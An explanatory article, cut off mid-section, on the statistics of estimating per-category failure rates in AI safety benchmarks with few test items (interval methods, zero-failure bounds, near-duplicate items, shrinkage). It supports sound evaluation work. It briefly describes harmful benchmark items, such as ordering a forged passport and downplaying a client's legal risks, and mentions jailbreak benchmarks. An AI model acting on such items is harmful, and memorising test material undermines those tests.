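# Estimating AI safety failure rates when each subdomain has few test items

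## Subdomain failure rates and why test items run short

An AI safety test gives a model a list of prompts or tasks and counts how often the model responds in a way the test's designers consider unsafe. Designers usually sort the list into categories of harm, such as fraud, self-harm or malware, and people who use the results often want a failure rate for each category as well as for the whole test. Many categories have only ten or twenty prompts. In a category of ten, a single response changes the failure rate by ten percentage points, so the category can look dangerous or safe because of which prompts its writers happened to think of. Survey statisticians have faced the same problem for decades, for instance when a national survey reaches only a handful of people in a county, and AI evaluators have recently begun to borrow their methods.

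### Items, judges and subdomains

An item is one test prompt or task. In some items, the harmful request is obvious. *AgentHarm* (Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues, 2024) tests agents, which are language models that can call tools such as web search and email, and one of its fraud items is a request to find a forger on the dark web and order a fake passport. In other items, the harmful request is part of an ordinary work task. In an example from *SafePro* (Zhou, Jangam and colleagues, 2026), the agent is told to write a legal memo on whether a company broke privacy law, and to play down the risks because the company is a lucrative client.

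A judge, either a person or an AI model, then decides whether the response counts as a failure, though sometimes fixed rules are used instead. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) catalogues 40 benchmarks (published, standardised tests) for agents. Of these, 28 score by rules, for example by checking whether the agent called a forbidden tool; seven rely on an AI judge; four mix the two; and only one, AgentHarm, scores against rubrics written by people.

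Tests define failure differently. *SORRY-Bench* (Xie, Qi and colleagues, 2024) counts any response with substantial content that helps with the unsafe request, even if the model adds ethical warnings. *AIR-Bench 2024* (Zeng, Yang and colleagues, 2024) scores help with the risky request as 0, an ambiguous answer as 0.5 and a refusal as 1. *AgentHarm* gives partial credit for completing part of a harmful task. The simplest and most common scheme marks each item as pass or fail, and the statistics below assume it. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 166 of them (79%) used such pass/fail proportions as their main or only measure, typically without any statement of uncertainty.

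A subdomain is a category for which evaluators report a separate score, and its raw failure rate is the fraction of its test items that the model fails. Evaluators want these separate rates because a single overall score can hide large differences between subdomains, as Kawano, Li and Parker (2026) point out in *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation*. An overall failure rate of 10% could mean 10% in every subdomain, or near-perfect behaviour in most and frequent failure in one.

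Even a fairly narrow category can hide such differences. Within hate speech, Zeng and colleagues found that models mostly refused prompts about age, while many had low refusal rates for prompts about occupation or genetic information. Xie and colleagues add that fine categories are useful in practice because benchmark users disagree about what a model should refuse. One company may let its model give legal advice, while another may consider that too risky. With separate scores, each can look at only the categories it cares about.

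### Two meanings of a failure rate

Suppose a model fails three of the ten items in a fraud category. Its failure rate on those items is exactly 30%, but that figure is only an estimate, and possibly a poor one, of how often the model would fail on fraud requests of that kind.

*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, US National Institute of Standards and Technology, NIST, 2026) uses the term *benchmark accuracy* for performance on the benchmark's fixed set of questions and *generalized accuracy* for performance on all potential questions similar to those. The choice of target affects how much uncertainty an evaluator should report. According to NIST's summary, *New Report*, the textbook margin of error suits generalized accuracy but is too wide for benchmark accuracy, because it includes uncertainty from the selection of questions,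 which is fixed for the benchmark. Two models can therefore differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

Some uncertainty remains even for a fixed item bank. A model may answer the same prompt differently on another run, and an evaluator may have the budget to grade only part of the bank. Kawano and colleagues address the second problem by treating the complete evaluation set as the population and estimating each subdomain's average from a random sample of it.

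For most safety purposes, the wider target is what matters, since users will not confine themselves to the ten prompts in the test. Here, *true failure rate* therefore means the share of items a model would fail if it were tested on every item the subdomain stands for. An evaluator who uses ten items to estimate that rate has to assume that they resemble a random draw from the larger pool. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) states this assumption for machine learning in general, where the observed error estimates the expected error over a fixed but unknown distribution from which the test data "are assumed to be sampled". People write safety items instead of drawing them at random, so the assumption can fail, and more careful arithmetic does not fix this.

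Neither target is the frequency of harm in actual use, which also depends on how often people send such requests. Yu and colleagues note that real-world frequencies differ by orders of magnitude between harm categories, and recommend calling benchmark results "empirical rates" or "sample proportions" and avoiding the word "probability".

### Sampling error, bias and variance

Sampling error is the difference between a raw rate and the true rate that comes from which items happened to be drawn. The standard model for it is binomial sampling. Let p be the true failure rate and n the number of items, each drawn independently from the pool. The probability of exactly k failures is then

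P(k failures) = [n! / (k! (n − k)!)] × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

The items need not be equally hard. If the model would fail a tenth of the items in the pool, it has a 10% chance of failing a randomly drawn one, whatever the mix of easy and hard prompts. With p = 10% and n = 10, the formula gives a 35% chance of no failures, a 39% chance of exactly one and a 26% chance of two or more. The same model could therefore receive a raw failure rate of 0%, 10% or 20%, depending only on which prompts were drawn.

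The standard error summarises this scatter in one number. It is the typical size of the sampling error, and for a raw rate it equals

standard error = √(p(1 − p) / n)

At a true failure rate of 10%, the standard error is 9.5 percentage points with 10 items, 6.7 with 20 and 4.7 with 40. Halving it takes four times as many items. A whole test of 280 items has a standard error of 1.8 points at the same rate, which is why the total can be fairly precise while the subdomain scores are very imprecise.

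Two more terms describe how an estimation method goes wrong. Its bias is the gap between the true rate and the average of its estimates over many repeated samples. Its variance measures how widely those estimates scatter around their own average (the standard error is the square root of the variance). Root mean squared error, or RMSE, combines the two into a typical distance between estimate and truth:

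RMSE² = bias² + variance

A raw rate has no bias under random sampling, so all its error is variance, but a biased estimate with less variance can be more accurate. If a subdomain's true failure rate is 20%, an estimate that ignores the data and is always 10% has no variance but a bias of 10 points, so its RMSE is 10 points. The raw rate's RMSE is 12.6 points with ten items, 10 with sixteen and 6.3 with forty, so the constant is more accurate with ten items and less accurate with forty. Nobody should publish a constant, which would be off by 40 points if the true rate were 50%. But Kawano and colleagues describe many statistical models for small groups as making the same tradeoff, accepting some bias to reduce variance. They conclude that evaluators must judge such models on total error, because variance alone would make them look more accurate than they are.

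### How many items published benchmarks hold

Ten items per subdomain is close to a convention. *JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024) has 100 harmful behaviours, ten in each of ten categories, as a common set of targets for jailbreaks, which are prompts built to get around a model's safeguards. Xie and colleagues also used ten per category, as did Andriushchenko and colleagues. The table describes the designs of these tests and contains no model scores.

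| Benchmark | Source | Subdomains | Distinct items per subdomain | Items including variants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JailbreakBench | Chao and colleagues | 10 | 10 | 100 |
| SORRY-Bench | Xie and colleagues | 44 | 10 | 440, plus 8,800 rewordings |
| AgentHarm | Andriushchenko and colleagues | 11 | 10 | 440 |
| AIR-Bench 2024 | Zeng and colleagues | 314 | 5 to 10 | 5,694 |
| SafePro | Zhou and colleagues | 9 | 4 to 67 | 275 |

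The last column can be misleading because many test items are variants of the same task. AgentHarm's 440 tasks are 110 base tasks in four versions each, with more or less detail and with or without a hint about which tool to call first. AIR-Bench 2024 averages about 18 prompts for each of its 314 most specific categories, but Zeng and colleagues started with five to ten base prompts per category and produced the rest by rewriting those in uncommon dialects or adding an appeal to authority. If a model always treated four versions of a task alike, forty results would carry no more information about the subdomain than ten. In practice they carry somewhat more because wording matters; Xie and colleagues found that their 20 kinds of rewording changed how often models complied. Still, a reworded request for a fake passport reveals little about how the model would handle a request involving insurance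 fraud.

SafePro, the 2026 benchmark in the table, divides its 275 tasks unevenly. They include 67 on property or financial loss but only 11 on system compromise, 9 on environmental harm and 4 on misuse of intellectual property, where one task changes the category's rate by 25 percentage points. *Owner-Harm* (2026), which covers harms that agents do to their own owners, also reports percentages for categories with ten, four and three tasks, though it gives the counts beside them. Older designs remain in use, and *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) uses the same 440 SORRY-Bench prompts in 44 categories.

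Much of this shortage comes from dividing the tests into narrow categories. SORRY-Bench also groups its 44 topics into four broad domains, which average 110 items each. AIR-Bench 2024 groups its 314 categories into 45 broader ones, which average about 127 prompts each. Using the broader categories gives an evaluator more items per category but less detail.

### Why items stay few

Writers can produce safety questions in large numbers by filling in templates, but few kinds of harm suit this method. *HELM Safety*, by Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues, includes 58,492 questions about social bias that were written this way. *SURE* (2026) describes red-teaming by experts, in which specialists try to provoke unsafe behaviour, as ideal but "resource-intensive". *ANCHOR* (2026) attributes gaps in the scenarios that agent benchmarks cover to the cost of manual annotation.

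For AgentHarm, Andriushchenko and colleagues tried generating tasks with language models, but the results were unrealistic and low quality, so they wrote every task by hand and had a second person review each one. For SafePro, Zhou and colleagues sent each task back and forth between its creator and a separate reviewer until it met all their requirements. SafePro's instructions are also more than eight times as long as AgentHarm's on average. Language models helped draft some of SafePro's tasks, so writing tasks may take less work as models improve, but a person still revised and reviewed those drafts.

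Running the items can also take a lot of time and computation. Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, estimate that a full pass over modern safety benchmarks can take hundreds of thousands of model responses. Agents are slower to test than chatbots. Li and colleagues report that testing took about eight hours with real software in an isolated environment, against 15 minutes when a language model imitated the tools, although the imitation produced false alarms 31.2% of the time. Some jailbreaks add many more queries. One automated attack that Chao and colleagues tested used about 256,000 on average, and they kept their set to 100 behaviours partly so that others could evaluate new attacks quickly. On the other hand, running AgentHarm's public test set on GPT-4o cost only $1 to $4 in September 2024, so the scarce resource there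 was plainly the labour of writing and checking tasks.

Human grading is the remaining expense. Xie and colleagues call it the gold standard but too slow to scale, so they collected more than 7,000 human judgments to find an AI judge that could replace human graders. Cheaper grading makes it easier to test more models on existing items, but it doesn't supply new ones.

### Twelve invented subdomains

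The worked example throughout is the following invented data set of one model's results on a safety test with twelve subdomains. Four subdomains have 10 items, four have 20 and four have 40.

| Subdomain (invented data) | Failures / items | Raw rate |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3/10 | 30% |
| B | 0/10 | 0% |
| C | 1/10 | 10% |
| D | 0/10 | 0% |
| E | 1/20 | 5% |
| F | 5/20 | 25% |
| G | 2/20 | 10% |
| H | 0/20 | 0% |
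| I | 3/40 | 7.5% |
| J | 9/40 | 22.5% |
| K | 2/40 | 5% |
| L | 2/40 | 5% |
| All | 28/280 | 10% |

The true failure rates are not given, so the reader has only the counts, as an evaluator would. A has the highest raw failure rate, followed by F and J, so a developer with time to fix one weakness before release would naturally start with A. But A's 30% is based on three failures, while J's 22.5% is based on nine. If the writers of A's ten items had replaced one request that the model fails with one that it handles safely, A's rate would be 20% and it would rank third. A may therefore not be the model's worst subdomain.

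## Raw failure rates and their margins of error

The 30% for subdomain A in the invented data is a raw rate, which survey statisticians call a direct estimate because it uses no data from the other eleven subdomains. It is unbiased under random sampling, and anyone who has the numbers of failures and test items can recompute it. Good behaviour in the other subdomains also can't lower the estimate for subdomain A.

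The drawback of a raw rate from few items is its large sampling error, so it needs an interval showing which true rates are compatible with the counts. The various formulas for this interval give nearly the same result with thousands of items, but with ten items they can differ enough to change what a reader concludes.

### The textbook interval

When n is large, raw rates from repeated samples form a roughly bell-shaped (normal) curve around the true rate p. This follows from the central limit theorem. About 95% of a normal curve lies within 1.96 standard errors of its centre, and the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n). The evaluator doesn't know p, so the textbook method puts the raw rate p̂ in its place:

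95% interval = p̂ ± 1.96 × √(p̂(1 − p̂) / n)

For J, with 9 failures in 40 items, this gives 22.5% ± 12.9 points, or 9.6% to 35.4%. For C, with one failure in ten, it gives −8.6% to 28.6%, which includes impossible negative rates. For B, with no failures in ten, the expression under the square root is zero, so the interval is 0% ± 0. This interval wrongly excludes every failure rate above zero, even though a model with a true failure rate of 10% would pass all ten items 35% of the time.

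The formula uses p̂ twice, as the centre of the interval and to work out its width. A sample that happens to contain unusually few failures therefore makes the model look safer and the estimate look more precise.

Statisticians judge an interval method by its coverage, which is the share of repeated samples in which its interval contains the true value. For a 95% interval, that share should be 95%. With ten items and a true failure rate of 10%, the textbook 95% interval contains the true rate only when the sample has between one and four failures, which happens 65% of the time.

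### Wilson, Clopper-Pearson and Beta intervals

Edwin Wilson's 1927 method avoids putting p̂ in place of p. It tries out every possible true rate p, calculates the standard error from that p, and keeps the rates that lie within 1.96 standard errors of the observed one. The limits are the two solutions of a quadratic equation. With z = 1.96, they are

[p̂ + z²/2n ± (z/2n) × √(4n p̂(1 − p̂) + z²)] / (1 + z²/n)

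For A, p̂ is 0.3 and n is 10, so the numerator is 0.492 ± 0.343 and the denominator is 1.384. The limits are therefore 10.8% and 60.3%. For J, the numerator is 0.273 ± 0.138 and the denominator is 1.096, so the limits are 12.3% and 37.5%. When there are no failures, the lower limit is zero and the upper limit simplifies to z²/(n + z²), which is 27.8% for ten items.

The Clopper-Pearson interval, often called "exact", uses the binomial formula directly rather than a normal approximation. If a test finds k failures, the lower limit is the true rate at which k or more failures would have a probability of 2.5%, and the upper limit is the rate at which k or fewer would have that probability. With no failures, the lower limit is 0%. This method guarantees coverage of at least 95%. Because failures come in whole numbers, coverage is usually higher, and the intervals are wider than they need to be.

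The third method is Bayesian. It starts from a prior, which is a distribution describing what the evaluator believes about the true rate before seeing any results. A common choice is a uniform prior, which treats every rate from 0% to 100% as equally plausible. After k failures in n items, the updated belief (the posterior) is

Beta(1 + k, 1 + n − k)

where Beta is a standard family of distributions on the range from 0 to 1. The interval runs from the 2.5th to the 97.5th percentile of this distribution. It also has a different meaning. A 95% confidence interval comes from a procedure that captures the true rate in 95% of repeated samples, whereas a Bayesian credible interval has a 95% probability of containing it, given the prior and the data. Most readers take every interval in the second sense.

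| Invented data | Textbook normal | Wilson | Clopper-Pearson | Beta, uniform prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B: 0/10 | 0% to 0% | 0% to 27.8% | 0% to 30.8% | 0.2% to 28.5% |
| C: 1/10 | −8.6% to 28.6% | 1.8% to 40.4% | 0.3% to 44.5% | 2.3% to 41.3% |
| A: 3/10 | 1.6% to 58.4% | 10.8% to 60.3% | 6.7% to 65.2% | 10.9% to 61.0% |
| J: 9/40 | 9.6% to 35.4% | 12.3% to 37.5% | 10.8% to 38.5% | 12.4% to 37.6% |

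J's Wilson interval lies entirely inside A's. A has the higher raw rate, but J's lower limit is higher, so the evidence against a low failure rate is slightly stronger for J. A's Wilson interval just excludes the test-wide average of 10%, but its Clopper-Pearson interval includes it, so which side of a limit a figure falls on should carry little weight.

Some safety evaluations already report their counts with such intervals. *PresenceBench* (2026), which tests how chat models adapt to a user's state, reports 13 safety failures in 360 cases, a rate of 3.61% with an exact interval of 1.94% to 6.10%. For one model, Gemini, it reports 2 failures in 90 cases, a rate of 2.22% with an interval of 0.27% to 7.80%. The textbook formula would have put Gemini's lower limit below zero.

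### What zero failures can rule out

A clean subdomain is the result that readers are most likely to misread, and three of the twelve invented subdomains are clean. What an evaluator wants here is an upper bound on the true rate. If that rate is p, the probability of n passes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this probability has fallen to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

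Statisticians call this approximation the rule of three. It works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3, and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. For B and D, with ten items each, the exact bound is 25.9% and the rule gives 30%. For H, with twenty items, the exact bound is 13.9% and the rule gives 15%. With forty items, the figures would be 7.2% and 7.5%.

These bounds are a little lower than the upper limits in the table because they are one-sided, with the whole 5% risk of error above the bound. A two-sided Clopper-Pearson interval allows only 2.5% above its upper limit, so after zero failures in n items that limit is roughly 3.7/n, compared with 3/n under the rule of three. Either convention is fine if the evaluator states which one applies.

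A model that fails one request in four could still get a perfect score on ten items. To bring the upper bound on the failure rate below 1%, an evaluator would need about 300 items without a single failure, thirty times as many as a typical category has.

### How the formulas perform in simulations

In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) used simulated tests, where the true rate is known, to measure how often each kind of interval contains it. They drew 100 true rates uniformly between 0 and 1 and, for each rate, generated 200 data sets at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 items). Even with 100 items, the textbook 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time, so they missed it 1.5 times as often as they should. They did worse on smaller tests. Wilson and Beta intervals stayed close to their stated coverage at every size, and Clopper-Pearson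 intervals were too wide.

The bootstrap, a popular alternative, also did badly. It estimates uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the observed results. If all 10 results are passes, every resample is also all passes, so the interval for 0 failures in 10 items again has zero width.

The 92.5% figure probably overstates how well the textbook interval works for safety tests. It comes from a uniform spread of true rates, many of them near 50%, where the normal approximation works fairly well, whereas developers hope for failure rates near zero. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) includes more of these extreme cases. The paper introduces evalstats, an open-source Python package that chooses statistical methods for small AI evaluations, and supports those choices with simulations. The pass/fail simulations used twelve true pass rates from 2% to 98%. The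 textbook interval contained the true rate 69.1% of the time with 15 items, 87.5% with 50 and 91.3% with 100. Wilson's coverage stayed between 94.6% and 96.0% at every size from 15 to 100. The table gives Arawjo's overall results for 95% intervals on simulated pass/fail data.

| Method | Average coverage | Coverage in the worst scenario | Average width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook normal | 82.6% | 16.6% | 18.2 points |
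| Bootstrap | 82.5% | 16.6% | 18.3 points |
| Wilson | 95.3% | 90.8% | 20.9 points |
| Clopper-Pearson | 97.6% | 95.0% | 23.0 points |

A simple calculation gives a figure close to the worst case of 16.6%. If the true failure rate is 2%, a sample of ten items contains no failures 82% of the time. Each of those samples produces the interval 0% ± 0, which excludes the true rate, so the interval contains the true rate at most 18% of the time.

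The most widely cited advice on error bars for AI evaluations, Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), nevertheless recommends the textbook formula. Miller tells evaluators to calculate standard errors from the central limit theorem, multiply by 1.96 for a 95% interval, and report the number of questions beside each score. But the advice assumes a large number of questions, and Miller's examples have between 164 and 9,622. Bowyer and colleagues accept that the formula works for tests with thousands of items. For the whole invented test, with 28 failures in 280 items, it gives 6.5% to 13.5%, while Wilson's gives 7.0% to 14.1%, a difference that would hardly matter. The danger is that an evaluator will follow Miller for the total and then use the same formula for each subdomain. Bowyer and colleagues argue that evaluators should treat each subtask of a large benchmark separately, because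 a large total doesn't justify a normal approximation for the parts.

There is less agreement on whether to use Bayesian methods. Bowyer and colleagues recommend either Wilson or Beta intervals for a single rate, and favour Bayesian methods more generally because they extend easily to harder problems, such as related test items. Arawjo chose Wilson, partly to keep the package consistently frequentist (based on how methods behave over repeated samples). Arawjo grants that Bayesian methods can use prior information and that readers already interpret intervals in the Bayesian way, but objects that users find priors hard to specify, some Bayesian intervals tended to be too wide, many Bayesian methods need heavy computation, and much of the intended audience expects frequentist output.

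The objection about computation doesn't apply to a single failure rate, because the Beta formula gives the interval directly. The prior is a more serious problem. A uniform prior has the same effect as adding one imaginary failure and one imaginary pass, which is a lot when there are only ten real items. If the true rate is 2%, a single failure in ten raises the lower limit of the Beta interval to 2.3%, so the interval contains the true rate only 82% of the time. Wilson therefore seems the safer default for a subdomain reported on its own. The Bayesian approach is more useful when the prior contains real information, for example from the other subdomains.

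Below 15 items, evalstats reports no statistics, so it would leave A, B, C and D blank, along with every category of JailbreakBench. This is mainly because false positives are hard to control when comparing models on such small samples. However, Arawjo recommends the Wilson interval for samples as small as ten items.

### Ten runs of one item are not ten items

Running the same items repeatedly can make the margin of error look too small, though evaluators may be tempted to do it because new items are expensive. Suppose a model always gives the same answer to a given prompt and fails 10% of the prompts in the pool. If an evaluator picks one prompt at random and runs it ten times, there is a 90% chance of seeing 0/10 failures and a 10% chance of seeing 10/10. Wilson's formula gives an upper limit of 28% for 0/10. But the evaluator should use the upper limit for 0/1, which is 79%, because all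 ten runs used the same prompt.

Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates the two sources of scatter. One comes from the choice of items, because some are harder than others, and the other from the model's varying answers to the same item. If an evaluator runs each of n items K times, the variance of the average failure rate is

variance = (item variance + run variance / K) / n

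Item variance measures how much the probability of failure differs between items. Run variance measures how much results vary between runs of the same item, averaged over all items. Both contribute to the margin of error of the estimated failure rate. Running each item more times reduces only the contribution from run variance, while adding items reduces both.

How much reruns help depends on the relative sizes of the item variance and the run variance. Miller considers a case where the items' probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1. The item variance is then 1/12 and the run variance 1/6, so running each item K times multiplies the total variance by (1 + 2/K)/3. Two runs remove a third of the variance and four remove half, but no number of runs can remove more than two thirds. Running ten items ten times each requires grading 100 responses, but is only as informative as running 25 items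 once.

Repeated runs probably help less on safety items, because models handle most of them the same way every time. *The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025) tested four fairly small open models on 876 harmful prompts, varying the random seed and the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is. At a temperature of 1.0, between 12.6% and 23.6% of prompts, depending on the model, changed category (refusal, partial help or full compliance) at least once across five seeds. *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (Kher, Wu and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that gives extra runs to the prompts on which the model's behaviour is most uncertain. The method needed over 40% fewer runs on three other benchmarks, but it had little advantage over spreading runs evenly on JailbreakBench's 100 harmful prompts, because GPT-4o mini behaved the same way on nearly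 all of them.

Suppose a model always fails 5% of the items in a subdomain, fails another 10% half the time and never fails the rest. Its true failure rate is 10%, with an item variance of 0.065 and a run variance of 0.025. Running each item ten times cuts the total variance per item from 0.09 to 0.0675, so ten items run ten times each give about as precise an estimate as 13 items run once.

Wang reports that when two models are compared on the same questions, mostly in tests of ability, run noise is typically larger than item noise, so averaging over runs helps a great deal. Much of the item noise cancels out in these comparisons because the same questions tend to be hard for both models. It doesn't cancel out when estimating a single model's failure rate, so Wang's result doesn't carry over to that case. Run noise alone is the right measure only when the evaluator cares about just those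 exact questions, as in Wang's example of a driving theory test with a published list of questions.

Reruns can also find prompts that fail occasionally. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) ran each prompt three times at a temperature of zero and, for several models, found no failures on a large majority of prompts. But three clean runs are weak evidence that a prompt rarely fails, because even if the runs are independent, the 95% upper bound on its failure probability is 63%. This uncertainty matters when many users will send similar requests.

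An evaluator who reruns items should average the runs within each item, then calculate the standard error from those averages. Miller warns against treating each answer as a separate item. The averages are not simple passes and failures, so the formulas for Wilson and Clopper-Pearson intervals don't apply directly. evalstats includes a version of Wilson's interval for repeated runs, but Arawjo has left its validation to later work. Miller also advises against lowering the temperature just to get steadier answers, because this changes the model's behaviour and can turn run variance into item variance. In the evenly spread example, a temperature of zero would triple the item variance, from 1/12 to 1/4.

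### Near-duplicate items

Items that are variants of one another cause a milder version of the same problem. Survey statisticians measure it with the design effect, the factor by which grouping inflates the variance:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of items from each source, such as a template or a base task. The intraclass correlation, ρ, is roughly the share of variation in results due to differences between sources. If ρ is 0, variants are as informative as unrelated items, and if it is 1, each source counts as a single item. The effective sample size is the number of items divided by the design effect.

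Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured this on GSM-Symbolic, a benchmark that generates many variants of each school maths problem from a template. Over repeated draws of 100 problems, the score's standard deviation was 2.7 percentage points when the problems came from 100 templates and 9.2 points when they came from ten. The usual 95% intervals, which assume independent items, were about as wide in both cases, so their coverage fell from 99% to 51%. The estimated ρ was 0.74.

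Grouping test items by source loses less information when the items within each source vary more. SWE-bench Verified asks models to fix real software problems from twelve code repositories, and differences between repositories accounted for only about 3% of the variation in a typical system's results. Even so, Qiu found that 40 tasks from two repositories gave only about as much information as 26 tasks chosen at random.

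AgentHarm has ten base tasks in each category and four versions of each, so m is 4. If its versions were as alike as GSM-Symbolic's variants, which is only a guess, the design effect would be 1 + 3 × 0.74 = 3.2, and the 40 items in a category would give about as much information as 12 independent ones. If J's 40 items in the invented data were also ten requests in four versions each, with the same ρ, its Wilson interval would widen from 12%–38% to about 8%–50%.

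Duplicates with nearly identical wording are easy to remove. Larsen combined prompts from two benchmarks and dropped any whose text was at least 90% similar to an earlier one. This check can miss two differently worded requests for the same fake passport.

For the variants that remain, Miller recommends clustered standard errors, which add a term for how similarly the items within each group behave. On one reading-comprehension benchmark, they were three times as large as ordinary standard errors. But this correction estimates the similarity from the test itself, and a small subdomain has too few groups for a good estimate. In simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, clustered intervals on small tests still contained the true value less often than they should, while a Bayesian model that represented the groups came close to its stated coverage. Qiu takes ρ from earlier results and multiplies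 the ordinary standard error by the square root of the design effect. On the GSM-Symbolic designs with fewer templates, this brought coverage back to between 93% and 98%.

These multipliers don't help when a subdomain has no failures, because the ordinary standard error is then zero and multiplying it still gives zero. A zero-failure bound based on the effective sample size still works. For 0 failures in 40 items, the upper bound on the failure rate is 7% if all the items are independent. If the items are four versions each of ten base tasks, the bound is about 21% with ρ at 0.74, and 26% if all four versions of a task always give the same result.

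## Multilevel shrinkage: pulling each rate toward the average

An interval shows how little ten items reveal about a subdomain, but the results from the other subdomains can add information. In the invented data, the model passed 90% of all its items, so someone who hadn't seen subdomain A's results would expect a failure rate of about 10% there. Three failures in ten are a reason to raise that estimate, though probably not all the way to 30%. Shrinkage is a way to work out how far to raise it, by moving each subdomain's rate toward a shared average, and moving it further when the subdomain has fewer items. Statisticians also call this partial pooling, because it falls between estimating every subdomain separately and giving them all the same rate.

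### The James-Stein result

The best-known argument for shrinkage is a theorem that James and Stein published in 1961, which Efron and Morris (1975), in *Data Analysis Using Stein's Estimator and its Generalizations*, explain and apply to real data. Suppose there are k unknown quantities and one measurement of each, with independent, normally distributed errors of variance 1. The obvious estimate of each quantity is its own measurement, Xᵢ. James and Stein instead start from a guess μᵢ for each quantity, made before seeing the data, and move the measurement toward it:

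estimate = μᵢ + (1 − (k − 2)/S) × (Xᵢ − μᵢ), where S = Σ(Xᵢ − μᵢ)²

If the measurements lie far from the guesses, S is large and the estimates stay close to the measurements. With three or more quantities, the estimates have a lower expected total squared error than the raw measurements, whatever the true values are. This error falls from k to 2 if the guesses are exactly right, and the advantage shrinks as the guesses get worse. Statisticians call the result Stein's paradox because it holds even when the quantities are unrelated. The result makes sense because random error usually makes a set of measurements more scattered than the true values, and pulling the measurements together corrects for this.

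Efron and Morris tested the method on 18 baseball players, using each player's batting average (the share of at-bats that produced a hit) over his first 45 at-bats of 1970 to predict his average for the rest of the season. They used the players' overall average as the shared guess, which changes k − 2 to k − 3 in the formula. The method moved each player's estimate about four-fifths of the way toward that overall average. Total squared error, on a scale that makes the players' sampling errors roughly equal, fell from 17.56 with the raw averages to 5.01 with the shrunken estimates.

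The theorem covers only the total error, so individual estimates can get worse. Three of the 18 predictions got slightly worse, including the one for the leading hitter, Clemente. His early average was .400, the formula lowered it to .290, and he hit .346 for the rest of the season. Efron and Morris point out that his record in other years already showed he was exceptional. With k quantities, the expected squared error for one of them can rise to about k/4 times that of its raw measurement, or 4.6 times with 18 players. They therefore tried limiting how far any estimate could move, and one such limit reduced the worst case to 1.5 times while keeping 80% of the reduction in total error. In a safety test, the estimate most at risk from shrinkage is the one for a subdomain much more dangerous than the rest.

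For pass/fail tests, even the guarantee about the total does not hold. Suppose a model always fails the items in one subdomain and never fails any others. The raw rates are exactly right every time, and any shrinkage makes them worse. *Stein's paradox is impossible in problems with finite sample space* addresses the general case, which includes any test with a fixed number of pass/fail items. The argument for shrinking failure rates therefore depends on whether the true rates are fairly close together.

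The original formula also requires equally precise measurements, so Efron and Morris chose players with exactly 45 at-bats. For unequal samples, they used a study of toxoplasmosis, a parasitic infection, among 5,171 people in 36 cities in El Salvador. Each city's figure was its excess of cases over the number expected, and they moved less precise figures further toward zero. The highest figure, 29% above expectation, had a standard error of 30 points and fell to 3.5%, which put that city in twelfth place. The next city, at 21% with a standard error of only 4 points, fell to 19% and took first place.

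### The beta-binomial model

The beta-binomial model applies the same idea to counts of failures. It assumes that each subdomain's true failure rate p comes from a shared Beta distribution with mean m and prior strength M:

p ~ Beta(mM, (1 − m)M)

The variance of this distribution is m(1 − m)/(M + 1), so a large M means that the true rates are close together. Given its true rate, a subdomain with n items produces k failures according to the binomial formula. Bayes' rule then gives an updated distribution for that subdomain,

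Beta(k + mM, n − k + (1 − m)M)

and its mean is the shrunken estimate:

estimate = (k + mM) / (n + M)

The effect is the same as adding M imaginary items, of which the model fails a share m. A uniform prior on a single rate is the special case with m = 50% and M = 2. Here, however, the evaluator estimates m and M from the whole test, an approach known as empirical Bayes. The formula is also a weighted average:

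estimate = w × (k/n) + (1 − w) × m, where w = n/(n + M)

If a subdomain has exactly M items, its raw rate and the average get equal weight. As n grows, w approaches 1 and the estimate approaches the raw rate.

The multilevel model treats subdomains as exchangeable. *Bounded Difference Concentration for Infinitely Exchangeable Sequences* (Lin, Frei and de la Peña, 2026) defines a sequence as exchangeable if reordering it leaves its joint probability distribution unchanged. For a safety test, this means that before seeing the results, the evaluator has no reason to expect more failures in subdomain A than in subdomain J. The true rates can still differ widely, as long as the subdomains' names give no clue about which are high. If the evaluator does have a clue, perhaps because the developer trained the AI to refuse only some kinds of request, they can replace the single average with a regression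 on that information.

De Finetti proved that an infinite exchangeable sequence behaves like independent draws from a common but unknown distribution, which connects exchangeability to the multilevel model. Lin and colleagues note that members of such a sequence therefore can't be negatively correlated, which evaluators can check. The exchangeability assumption would fail if training that made an AI model stricter about some harms systematically made it laxer about others.

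A Beta is a convenient choice for the common distribution, but De Finetti's theorem doesn't require it, and it is sometimes a poor choice. Verine, Le Bronnec and colleagues, in *Estimating Pass@k from Fewer Samples with Hierarchical Bayesian Priors*, pool results across coding tasks in a similar way. They found that a separate component for rates of exactly zero was particularly informative when many success rates were near zero. A safety test may need the same addition if a model almost never fails in most subdomains but often fails in a few.

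### Shrinking the invented data

For the invented data, m is the overall failure rate of 10%. Estimating M takes more work, because the raw rates vary partly through sampling error and only partly through real differences. The heterogeneity statistic X² measures their total variation:

X² = Σ nᵢ(p̂ᵢ − p̂)² / [p̂(1 − p̂)]

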